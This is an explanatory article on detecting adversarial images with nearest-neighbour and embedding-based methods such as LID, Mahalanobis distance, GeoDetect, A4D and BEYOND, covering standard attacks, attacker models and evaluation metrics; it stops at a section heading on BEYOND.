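# Detecting adversarial examples from neighbourhood relations in self-supervised embeddings

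## What are adversarial examples, detectors and self-supervised embeddings?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, and a person sees no difference between the original and the altered copy. A neural network that labelled the original correctly gives the copy another label, often with high confidence. One defence is to train a classifier that handles such inputs correctly. Another is to add a detector and reject inputs that look altered. Some detectors use a separate, self-supervised network, meaning one trained without labels, to turn images into vectors called embeddings. They then check whether the input's embedding has the usual relation to those of its neighbours, the images closest to it in that space. How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows and how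 one measures success, and the literature is imprecise about both.

### The change and its budget

The definition in general use is the one that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write down. A classifier $g$ computes a score $g_k(x)$ for each class $k$ and picks the class with the highest score. Let $x$ be an image that it correctly puts in class $y$. An altered image $x'$ is adversarial if

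$$\arg\max_k g_k(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x,x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

The last condition keeps $x'$ a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the choice of distance $d$. Under the L-infinity norm, the distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, while under the L2 norm it is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

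A common L-infinity budget is 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 scales these to the range from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker move each red, green and blue value by up to eight steps in either direction. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 colour values, and the attacker may change all of them at once. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a change with an L2 length of about 1.74. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests its detector, BEYOND, on the same images with an L2 budget of 0.5. That is less than a third of 1.74, so budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable.

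In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a change of eight steps out of 255 can be enough to fool a network. A linear model multiplies each of its $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with $n$, even though no input changes by more than $\epsilon$. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

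### The standard attacks

The trick became the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss $L$ with respect to the image, which gives for each colour value the direction that makes the classifier more wrong, and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in that direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead of one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

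$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back inside the budget. For L-infinity that means clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. The attacker often starts from a random point inside the budget and may restart many times.

The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack searches for the image $x'$ closest to the original $x$ that the classifier puts in a class the attacker has chosen, without fixing a limit on the distance in advance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) describes using gradient descent to minimise $\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(x')$, where $\ell$ falls as the chosen class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes. A binary search finds the constant $c$ that balances closeness against success.

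AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The others are FAB, which also uses gradients, and Square Attack, which doesn't. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers and, in all but two cases, found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences.

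Many of those overestimates come from gradient masking, where the defence looks robust because the attacker's optimiser fails, although successful attacks exist. For example, when a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein divided the scores of one published CIFAR-10 classifier with this problem by a constant. This changed none of its decisions, since the highest score stayed the highest, but it restored the gradients, and PGD then gave a far lower and more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness.

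Adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on attacked images with their correct labels, has held up best as a defence. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimisation around a maximisation. The inner maximisation searches for the worst change within the budget, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to lower the loss on it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Of four later adversarially trained classifiers that He and colleagues tested against AutoAttack, the best kept 66.20%, which still leaves an unsafe error rate of about a third. Because attacked images are so hard to classify correctly, researchers turned to only detecting them.

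### What a detector is

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines a detector as a classifier with one extra output, ⊥, meaning "rejected". Most detectors fit this definition by combining an ordinary classifier with a separate function that gives each input a suspicion score. If the score passes a threshold, the system outputs ⊥; otherwise it outputs the classifier's label.

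The defender chooses the detection threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. Tramèr counts a rejected clean image as an error, just like a mislabelled one, since otherwise a detector that rejected everything would be considered perfect.

### Encoders trained without labels

The detectors discussed here compute the suspicion score from an image's embedding, the vector that an encoder network outputs for that image. A self-supervised encoder learns without labels, usually by learning to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which is the simplest example and the encoder used in the main experiments on BEYOND.

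Training goes as follows. From one photograph $x$ the program makes two "views", $x_1$ and $x_2$, by random cropping, recolouring and the like. Both go through the same encoder, which consists of a large image network and, on top of it, a small network called the projection head. The results are two vectors, $z_1$ and $z_2$. A second small network, the prediction head, turns $z_1$ into $p_1$, which should match $z_2$. The measure of the match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The loss is its negative,

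$$D(p_1,z_2) = -\cos(p_1,z_2), \qquad \cos(a,b) = \frac{a^{\top} b}{\|a\|_2\,\|b\|_2},$$

averaged with the same term for the views in swapped roles, $D(p_2,z_1)$.

The encoder can minimise the loss without learning anything about the images. If it gives every image the same vector, all the views match and the loss reaches its minimum of −1. SimSiam prevents this "collapse" with a stop-gradient, which treats $z_2$ in the term $D(p_1,z_2)$ as a fixed target, so that training adjusts the network only through $p_1$. Chen and He tested the stop-gradient by training the encoder on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, then freezing it and fitting a linear classifier with labels on top. Accuracy was 67.7% with the stop-gradient and 0.1%, which is chance, when they removed it and kept everything else the same. It is less clear why the stop-gradient works. Chen and He conjecture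 that it makes training alternate between two sets of unknowns, and they support the idea with some small experiments.

Contrastive methods such as SimCLR also pull the embeddings of two views of one image together, but they avoid collapse by pushing the embeddings of different images apart, so a constant output no longer minimises the loss. This requires many different images for comparison. SimCLR benefits from batches of around 4,096, while SimSiam works well with 256.

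CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI published in 2021, is self-supervised only in a loose sense. It learns from images paired with text, pulling each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other texts. This requires no class labels, but it does rely on text that people wrote. CLIP's loss also does not directly reward similar embeddings for two crops of the same image.

SimSiam's loss does not address adversarial changes. Its views differ in crop and colour, and an encoder that is stable under those changes may still be vulnerable to others. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked seven self-supervised networks (SimSiam was not among them) and one trained with labels. On ImageNet, the accuracy of MoCoV3, the most robust of the seven, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, while that of the label-trained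 network fell from 76.1% to 34.5%. MoCoV3 did somewhat better, but an attacker can also target the self-supervised encoder that a detector relies on.

### Two meanings of "neighbour"

An image can have two kinds of neighbour in an embedding space. A stored neighbour is a reference image, kept by the defender, whose embedding lies near that of the input. The detector selects these images for their closeness, so the evidence comes from what they show. If the classifier labels the input a truck but the closest stored images are all frogs, the label is suspect.

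An augmented neighbour is a copy of the input that has been altered, for example by cropping, flipping or recolouring. The defender doesn't need a library to search for neighbours. The copy is a neighbour by construction, and the detector tests whether its embedding is close to the input's. BEYOND makes 50 such copies and computes two counts. Label consistency is the number of copies that receive the label the classifier gave the input. Representation similarity is the number of copies whose embeddings are close to the input's, measured by cosine similarity.

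### Two attackers

A detector-unaware attack targets the classifier without accounting for the detector, though the attacker may know every weight of the classifier. AutoAttack is a strong attack, but it is detector-unaware when run against the classifier alone. An adaptive attacker also knows the detector and searches for an image that fools both.

The term "limited knowledge" means different things in different papers on these attackers. Carlini and Wagner distinguish zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge adversaries. Their limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have the trained detector. In the BEYOND paper, He et al. use "limited knowledge" for an attacker who knows everything about the classifier but doesn't know the detection strategy. Carlini and Wagner would call this attacker zero-knowledge, the weakest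 of their three types, and they think any detector should trivially pass this test. Readers who apply Carlini and Wagner's definition to BEYOND's limited-knowledge results will therefore think the test was harder than it was.

### Counting successes

Most papers on detection report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It equals the area under the curve that plots the share of attacked images flagged against the share of clean images flagged as the threshold varies. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. An AUC below 50% means that attacked images tend to get lower suspicion scores than clean ones, and adaptive attackers achieve this.

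An invented example shows what an AUC can hide. Suppose a classifier labels 100 clean images correctly, and an attacker makes one altered copy of each, all of which it gets wrong. Detector A ranks the 200 images from most to least suspicious: 20 attacked images, 10 clean ones (perhaps blurred or badly lit), the other 80 attacked images, and the other 90 clean ones. The top 20 attacked images outrank all 100 clean ones, which makes 2,000 pairs, and the other 80 outrank 90 clean ones, which makes 7,200. The attacked image therefore ranks higher in 9,200 of the 10,000 possible pairs of one attacked and one clean image, giving an AUC of 92%.

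Detector B puts 84 attacked images on top, then 50 clean, then 16 attacked, then 50 clean. Its pairs come to 8,400 plus 800, so its AUC is 92% too. The two are nonetheless very different instruments:

| Clean images flagged | Attacked images A can flag | Attacked images B can flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 84 |
| 10 | 100 | 84 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 |

The detection rate at a fixed false positive rate comes from a single row of this table. At a false positive rate of 5%, a common choice, A catches 20% of attacks and B catches 84%. The AUC does not reflect this difference because it averages over all false positive rates, including those too high for practical use. Rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range, so a detector that caught no attacks there and every attack above it would still have an AUC of 95%. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask for the detection rate at a false positive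 rate of 1%.

Real detectors also have the gap between AUC and detection rate at low false positive rates, though it is smaller. For PGD on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues report an AUC of 96.48% for BEYOND with SimSiam, but detection rates of 82.80% at 5% false positives and 69.50% at 3%. They state a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the detection rates but none for the AUC, so the comparison is rough.

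Neither measure evaluates the classifier and detector together. Robust accuracy with detection, which follows from Tramèr's definition of risk, does. It is the share of images for which the system labels the clean original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered version within the budget. At the threshold where detector A flags five of the 100 clean images, those five don't count towards the score. Each of the other 95 counts only if A flags its attacked copy, and A flags only 20 copies, so the score is at most 20%. If the threshold is changed so that A rejects images more readily, it flags all the attacked copies and ten clean images, and the score rises to 90%.

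That 90% is an upper bound, because the hypothetical attacker tried only one altered copy per image. The definition covers all altered copies, and a better search might find one that succeeds. Many papers also measure something weaker. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021), for instance, reports the share of attacks that succeed at a fixed false positive rate. This is a sensible way to grade an attack, but as a grade for a defence it leaves out the clean originals. A detector that rejected every image would reduce the attacker's success rate to zero, but its robust accuracy with detection would also be zero.

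## Can neighbours drawn from stored data reveal an attack?

Neighbours drawn from stored data can reveal an attack, as long as the attacker does not account for the detector. Some reported scores are close to perfect, but scores vary widely with the attack and with the network that supplies the embeddings. The earliest detectors of this kind took embeddings from the classifier under attack, which was trained on labelled data. Later ones used pretrained encoders such as CLIP. In both cases, a stored neighbour's label or its distance from the input can reveal an attack.

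### Neighbours with the wrong label

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check labels at every layer of the classifier. A neural network processes an image in stages, called layers, and the output of each layer is a vector that can serve as an embedding. The defender runs every training image through the finished classifier and stores all these vectors together with the image's label. For a new image $x$, the program finds the $k$ stored images with the most similar vectors (by cosine similarity), separately at each layer. It then counts how many of them disagree with a proposed label $j$:

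$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l}\big|\{i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\}\big|,$$

where $l$ is the number of layers and $\Omega_\lambda$ is the collection of labels that the $k$ neighbours have at layer $\lambda$.

Papernot and McDaniel reason that when a classifier labels an altered image of a frog as a truck, the image's neighbours in the stored data are frogs at the early layers and trucks only at later ones. The early neighbours therefore don't match the final label. To avoid this mismatch, an attacker has to make the image resemble trucks at every layer, which is harder to do with a small change.

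In an invented example, a classifier has four layers and $k=10$. The altered frog's ten neighbours include 1, 2, 5 and 9 trucks at successive layers, and the rest are frogs. The count against "truck" is then 9 + 8 + 5 + 1 = 23, and the count against "frog" is 1 + 2 + 5 + 9 = 17. Both are high. To judge how high, the defender computes the same count for a calibration set of clean images kept out of training, counting against each image's true label. The p-value of label $j$ is the share of calibration images that score at least $\alpha(x,j)$. If 30 of 1,000 calibration images score 17 or more and 8 score 23 or more, the p-value is 3% for "frog" and 0.8% for "truck".

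The method outputs the label with the largest p-value, in this case "frog", and calls that p-value the credibility of the prediction. It can therefore correct the classifier as well as flag an input. A defender who only needs detection can reject every image with a credibility of 5% or less. This rejects at most about 5% of clean images if they come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Neither the stored vectors nor the calibration requires any attacked examples. The method also kept accuracy about the same on clean images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, labelling 90.9% correctly, against 90.6% for the classifier alone.

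However, ordinary training does not arrange a classifier's inner layers for nearest-neighbour search. *Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) therefore attaches small encoders to the early layers and trains them on pairs of images, pulling pairs from the same class together and pushing other pairs apart. The detector counts the disagreeing labels among the ten nearest training images in each encoder's space. Both the classifier and the encoders undergo adversarial training, so this version does need attacked examples. On SVHN, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05, PGD reduced the classifier's accuracy to 22.59%. With the detector added, the system withstood 79.69% of the attacks.

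Zizzo and colleagues placed encoders only on the first two or three layers, because encoders on deeper layers helped less. As an attacked image passes through the classifier, its features increasingly resemble those of the class the attacker wants. This is a basic weakness of checking labels in the classifier's own features. The last layers represent the content of an image best, but by then the attack has already moved the image close to neighbours with the wrong label.

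### Neighbours at unusual distances

Those deep layers are still useful to a detector that measures distances and ignores labels. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) examines how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In an even three-dimensional cloud, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight. The growth rate thus gives the dimension of the surroundings, and the dimension around a single point is called its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

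Clean images vary in a limited number of ways, so their embeddings should fill relatively few dimensions. An attack can change every pixel and use directions in which clean images hardly vary. Ma and colleagues expect it to push the embedding to a place whose neighbours come from several different groups and together span more dimensions. They estimate LID from the distances $r_1 \le \dots \le r_k$ to the $k$ nearest stored examples:

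$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose an image has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Dividing each distance by the largest and taking natural logarithms gives −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. Their mean is −0.592, so the estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If a second image has neighbours at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms are −0.163, −0.105, −0.051 and 0. Their mean is −0.080, and the estimate rises to about 12.5. Almost all of the second image's neighbours are near the outer edge of its neighbourhood, as is typical in a space of many dimensions. The formula uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten would not change either estimate.

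Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) can separate clean images from attacked ones when simpler measures cannot. In an illustration by Ma and colleagues, a clean point and an attacked point have the same number of neighbours, the same mean distance to them and the same estimated density, but the clean point has an LID of 1.53 and the attacked point has an LID of 4.36.

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector compares each input with 100 randomly chosen clean training images. On CIFAR-10, it uses the 20 nearest of these to compute one LID value for each of the classifier's 26 layers. A logistic regression turns the 26 values into a suspicion score. It is trained on clean images, attacked images and copies with random noise of the same size as the attack, which teach it not to flag harmless noise. The detector therefore needs attacked examples for training, even though its reference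 images are all clean.

The AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98.94% for an optimisation attack of the Carlini and Wagner type, but only 82.38% for a single-step gradient attack. So an attack that is better at fooling the classifier isn't necessarily harder to detect. A regression trained only on the single-step attack still reached 93.32% on the optimisation attack. Most of the signal came from the deepest layers, where counting labels works worst.

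Ma and colleagues ran the attacks with default settings and called their results preliminary. Lu, Chen and Yu soon reported limitations of LID in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018). In one set of experiments, they varied how confidently the attacked images fooled the classifier. In another, they made the images on a different network and then transferred them, and LID was ineffective against these. This gap is serious because a transfer attack requires no knowledge of the detector and no access to the classifier's weights.

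The Mahalanobis detector, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the stored images with a statistical summary. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) describes it as modelling how likely an input is to be adversarial with one Gaussian distribution per class. The defender stores means and covariances of the classifier's features, and the score is the distance

$$M(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

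from the embedding $z$ to the nearest class mean $\mu$. The covariance $\Sigma$ adjusts for how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. A shift of three units then adds a distance of 0.3 in the first direction and 3 in the second, although both shifts are equally long.

Fitting the Gaussians requires only clean images, but the detector is usually also tuned to the attack. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, tested it with and without this tuning on Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class version of ImageNet. For a ResNet-34 classifier, the AUC against PGD was 91.52% with tuning and 13.14%, far below chance, without it. Both variants score the same on FGSM, which suggests that the second was tuned on FGSM and then applied to the other attacks.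 For another classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, the second variant reached 98.29% against PGD, slightly more than the first. A defender without examples of the right attack could not have known which result to expect.

LID and Mahalanobis distance both reduce an image's surroundings to one number per layer, which discards the relations among its neighbours, but a graph can preserve them. *MARGIN* (2017) makes each clean or attacked example a node and links examples that are neighbours in the classifier's latent space, the space of its inner-layer outputs. For FGSM and a Carlini and Wagner attack, statistics that used the graph separated clean from attacked examples much better than the same statistics without it.

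Abusnaina and colleagues built on the same kind of structure in their latent neighbourhood graph (2021). The defender stores both clean and attacked reference examples. For each input, the program builds a graph from the input and nearby references. A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then classifies the whole graph as clean or attacked. The defender needs attacked examples both as stored references and as training cases. The detector can therefore use an input's resemblance to known attacks as well as its difference from clean data, but it depends on which attacks the defender collected.

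### GeoDetect

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) applies the older distance scores to encoders trained on images paired with text. It tests CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text, as well as ALBEF and TCL, which add a third encoder that fuses the two embeddings into one.

For each input, GeoDetect draws a random batch of clean reference embeddings, 128 for CLIP and 64 for the other two models. It can then compute any of four scores:

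- The k-NN score is the mean Euclidean distance to the ten nearest embeddings in the batch.
- The LID score uses the formula above at several layers, with the 100 nearest of 128 embeddings for CLIP and the 40 nearest of 64 for ALBEF and TCL.
- Kernel density estimation (KDE) places a small bell-shaped bump on each reference point and averages their heights at the input. A low value is suspicious.
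- The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the mean of the clean data, adjusted by their covariance.

The neighbours here are close only in a loose sense. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random batch of 128 images will contain at least one image of the input's class only about one time in eight. The scores therefore mostly measure how an embedding lies relative to clean photographs in general, with little information about whether it lies among images of the same class.

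Hasanebrahimi and colleagues trace the method's success to anisotropy, meaning that the embeddings spread out much more in some directions than in others. One of their measures is the effective rank, which is calculated from the singular values of the embedding matrix. These values show how much the data extend in each direction. After scaling them to add up to 1, one computes their entropy $H$, and the effective rank is $e^H$. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, because almost everything lies along one direction. After adjustment for embedding size, the image-text models all had lower effective ranks than a ResNet-50 classifier trained with labels. Two other measures also indicated that the image-text models were more anisotropic.

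The theoretical argument rests on several assumptions. The clean embeddings have an anisotropic covariance $\Sigma$ and lie within a small distance $\alpha$ of a curved surface, or manifold, in the embedding space. Clean and attacked embeddings each follow a Gaussian distribution. The attacker tries to make the attacked distribution as different as possible from the clean one, which under these assumptions leads to

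$$z'=\lambda(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}z,$$

where $\lambda>0$ is a constant from the optimisation and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda=1$, a component of the embedding along a direction of variance 9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, while one along a direction of variance 0.01 keeps 99%. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that the attack suppresses the directions along the manifold relative to those that lead away from it, and that the attacked embedding ends up at least some distance $\gamma$ from the manifold. Their theorem then states that if $\gamma>3\alpha$,

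$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z'-z_u\|>\mathbb{E}\,\|z-z_u\|,$$

where $z_u$ is a random clean embedding. On average, in other words, the attacked version of an image lies further from clean images than its original does.

The bounds on $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ do not by themselves guarantee that neighbours drawn from stored data will reveal an attack. Suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly along a line 100 units long. A point at one end is on average 50 units from the others. If an attack moves it off the line, to one unit above the middle, its average distance to the others drops to about 25. The argument holds when the clean points lie so close together that distances along the manifold hardly matter, which isn't true of a random batch of photographs. The theorem also compares an attacked image with its own original, whereas a detector has to tell it apart from other clean images, some of which are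 themselves far from the rest.

The measurements provide stronger support. In a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, attacked embeddings had a larger share of their energy in directions where clean embeddings have little. The ten main directions of the clean data also reconstructed attacked embeddings less accurately than clean ones.

The detection results depend on what the attack targets. All the image attacks have an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and run for ten steps. One version is meant to shift the output of the image encoder, and another, possible only for ALBEF and TCL, is meant to shift the fused embedding. The table gives the AUC on ImageNet in per cent. The baseline, MCM, is an existing test for unusual inputs, based on how well an image matches the class prompts.

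| Score | CLIP (ResNet-50), attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on image embedding | ALBEF, attack on fused embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 99.65 | 98.60 | 51.92 |
| LID | 99.31 | 91.85 | 78.77 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.62 | 99.94 | 81.41 |
| KDE | 98.72 | 96.78 | 66.83 |
| MCM | 86.10 | 92.15 | 63.03 |

The high scores in the first two columns are not very surprising, because the attack is designed to move the image embedding and the detector measures whether that embedding has moved. When the attack targets the fused embedding, the k-NN score, which uses only the image encoder, is barely better than chance on ImageNet. LID, which includes the fused layer, performs better.

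The k-NN score did even worse in image-text retrieval, where the system matches pictures with captions. For TCL on the Flickr30k dataset, its AUC was 96.10% for the attack on the image embedding but 32.89% for the attack on the fused embedding. In the second case, attacked images tended to lie nearer to their clean neighbours than clean images did, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the theorem. False alarms are also a problem. LID, which scores 91.85% in the table, flags 29.41% of clean images when it is set to catch 95% of attacks.

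The four variants also differ in how much they depend on attacked examples. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues mix clean and attacked embeddings and use a random 80% for calibration. LID needs the attacked embeddings to train a logistic regression. The other three scores use only clean data, and attacked examples are used only to choose the threshold, which does not affect the AUC. A defender could set that threshold from clean images alone by fixing the false positive rate. The results all assume an attacker who does not know about the detector, and adaptive attacks lower most of them considerably.

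### Prototypes in a purpose-built encoder

Li, Angelov and Suri (2024), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Adversarial Attack Detection*, train a new encoder for the task with 50,000 unlabelled clean images from ImageNet. Part of the training is contrastive learning that uses whichever pair of alterations makes an image's two views hardest to match, rather than a random pair.

The stored references are prototypes, especially representative images found where the embeddings are densest. A second part of the loss pulls each embedding towards its own prototype and away from the others. On its own, this part would blur the differences between images that share a prototype, so a "discrimination bank" stores up to ten individual embeddings per prototype, and a third part of the loss keeps these apart. Li and colleagues expect an attacked image to deviate from the prototype of its correct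 class.

The method discards the bank after training, along with the layers used for the prototype loss. The stored neighbours therefore shape the encoder but are not available for comparison when a new image arrives. The paper does not specify how the system classifies an embedding as clean or attacked, which makes the results hard to interpret and reproduce.

On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the largest version of the detector correctly identified 93.8% of clean images as clean and 86.8% of attacked images as attacked, averaged over seven attacks. Without the new losses, the same network's figures were 60.1% and 52.3%.

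Some of the attacks were mild. FGSM had a budget of 0.008, which lets it change each colour value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. PGD's listed step size of 0.02 is twice its budget of 0.01, so each step moves a colour value to the edge of the allowed range or past it, and the attack cannot make fine adjustments.

### Text prompts as reference points

CLIP places images and sentences in the same space, so a sentence can also serve as a reference point. Krakover and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the input image and each of ten sentences about image damage, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". To measure how these similarities normally vary, they also compute them for 200 clean images. They then standardise the similarities and find the first principal component, which is the direction in which the clean images differ most. A new image's suspicion score is its position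 along that direction.

This detector, A4D, needs no access to the classifier. In GeoDetect's experiments the attacker targets the encoder that supplies the embeddings, whereas in A4D's the attacker targets a separate classifier and not CLIP. With a Wide ResNet classifier on Tiny-ImageNet, A4D's AUC was 99.67% for PGD and 99.75% for AutoAttack, but only 78.03% for C&W and 77.55% for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary.

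Krakover and colleagues attribute the difference to how the changes look. PGD and similar attacks add something like noise, which CLIP is sensitive to, while the changes from C&W and DeepFool follow the edges of objects. The size of the changes may also matter, since C&W and DeepFool are designed to keep them small, while the other attacks had a budget of 8/255.

Krakover and colleagues call A4D "zero-shot", meaning that it works without examples of attacks. The final calculation needs no such examples, but they were used in designing the method. The researchers chose the sentences by hand based on their performance on a validation set, and they used attacked images to choose the principal component over simpler ways of combining the similarities. Small changes in wording can affect performance. "An image with noise" was among the final ten sentences, while "A noisy image" failed to separate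 clean from attacked images for any attack.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, published in October 2026, use 70 prompts about ordinary content, grouped into animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An image's similarities to all 70 form its response profile, which their program condenses into 43 numbers. Some describe how strongly the image matches each group. Others measure how far the profile lies from those of clean images, using a squared Mahalanobis distance. Another set comes from a graph that links prompts with similar meanings. If $s_i$ is the image's similarity to prompt $i$ and $A_{ij}$ the strength of the link between prompts $i$ and $j$, the graph's "energy" is

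$$E=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2 .$$

It is low when related prompts get similar responses and high when, for instance, an image matches one prompt about dogs well and another badly.

A small neural network learns to classify the profile of 43 numbers from clean and attacked examples. On CIFAR-10 with one version of CLIP, the AUC for C&W was 99.59% when the network trained on C&W images and 90.35% when it trained only on PGD images. A much simpler detector, which uses only CLIP's highest class probability, sometimes does better. On Tiny-ImageNet with the same encoder, it scored higher than the profile on four of the five attacks, including PGD (99.42% against 98.15%). On STL-10, another set of photographs, the simpler detector scored 67.43% for PGD, while the profile scored 98.02%.

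Two of the 43 numbers come from altered copies of the image rather than from stored references. They measure how much the embedding and the profile change when the program slightly shifts or blurs the image or adjusts its contrast. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's test on CIFAR-10 with PGD, the prompt-group statistics alone caught 74.10% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding the two stability numbers raised this to 88.25%, more than any other single addition did. The altered copies also account for much of the full detector's running time, which is about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for GeoDetect's k-NN score.

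### Do self-supervised embeddings separate attacks better?

Pretrained encoders have practical advantages. GeoDetect's k-NN score works for retrieval, where there are no class labels, and A4D can check inputs for a classifier whose internals are unavailable. None of these papers applies the same score to the same attacked images using two encoders with the same architecture, one trained with labels and the other without. That comparison would show whether self-supervised embeddings also separate attacked from clean images better than supervised embeddings do.

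Hasanebrahimi and colleagues come close, since they use both a supervised ResNet-50 and a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. But they compare only the two models' anisotropy and do not report how well GeoDetect works on the supervised network. Vashagh and Razavi-Far hold the encoder fixed and vary the detector under detector-aware attacks.

Krakover and colleagues compared A4D with the Mahalanobis detector, which reads the classifier's own supervised features. A4D's average over the attacks was clearly higher on three of four classifiers, for example 92.53% against 76.97% on the Wide ResNet. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, the tuned Mahalanobis detector averaged 88.85% against A4D's 84.97%, though the Mahalanobis average leaves out AutoAttack. The two detectors differ in their encoder, their score, and whether the attacker has targeted the network that supplies the embeddings. An independent network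 trained with labels might have had the same advantage as CLIP, so without that control one can't credit the result to CLIP's training.

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned several self-supervised encoders on the same data they used for supervised detectors, which learn from labelled clean and attacked images. The table shows the percentages of clean and attacked images recognised as such after training on ImageNet-R. DINOv2 is a large self-supervised encoder built by other researchers, and DTBA is the best supervised detector on ImageNet-R.

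| Detector | ImageNet-R, clean / attacked | CIFAR-10, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| DTBA | 92.2 / 85.2 | 85.3 / 76.9 |
| DINOv2 | 93.4 / 84.5 | 92.4 / 81.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 93.5 / 87.9 | 92.9 / 85.7 |

On familiar data, the supervised detector caught slightly more attacks than DINOv2. On CIFAR-10, which none of the three had trained on, its detection of attacks fell by 8.3 points, compared with 2.8 for DINOv2 and 2.2 for Li and colleagues' encoder. This suggests that self-supervised embeddings help mainly when the images change. The evidence is weak because the detectors also differ in architecture and size, and "supervised" here means trained with labels for whether an image is clean or attacked, not for what it shows. In addition, the source the paper cites for DTBA is about attacking radio-signal classifiers, so it is unclear how well DTBA represents supervised detectors for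 photographs.

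## How does a detector built from altered copies of the input work?

BEYOND rejects an input if too few of its 50 altered copies receive the label that the classifier gave the original, or if too few have embeddings close to the original's. According to He and colleagues, an attacker can easily push one image's embedding into the wrong region, but will struggle to do the same for all its altered copies.

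### The two networks

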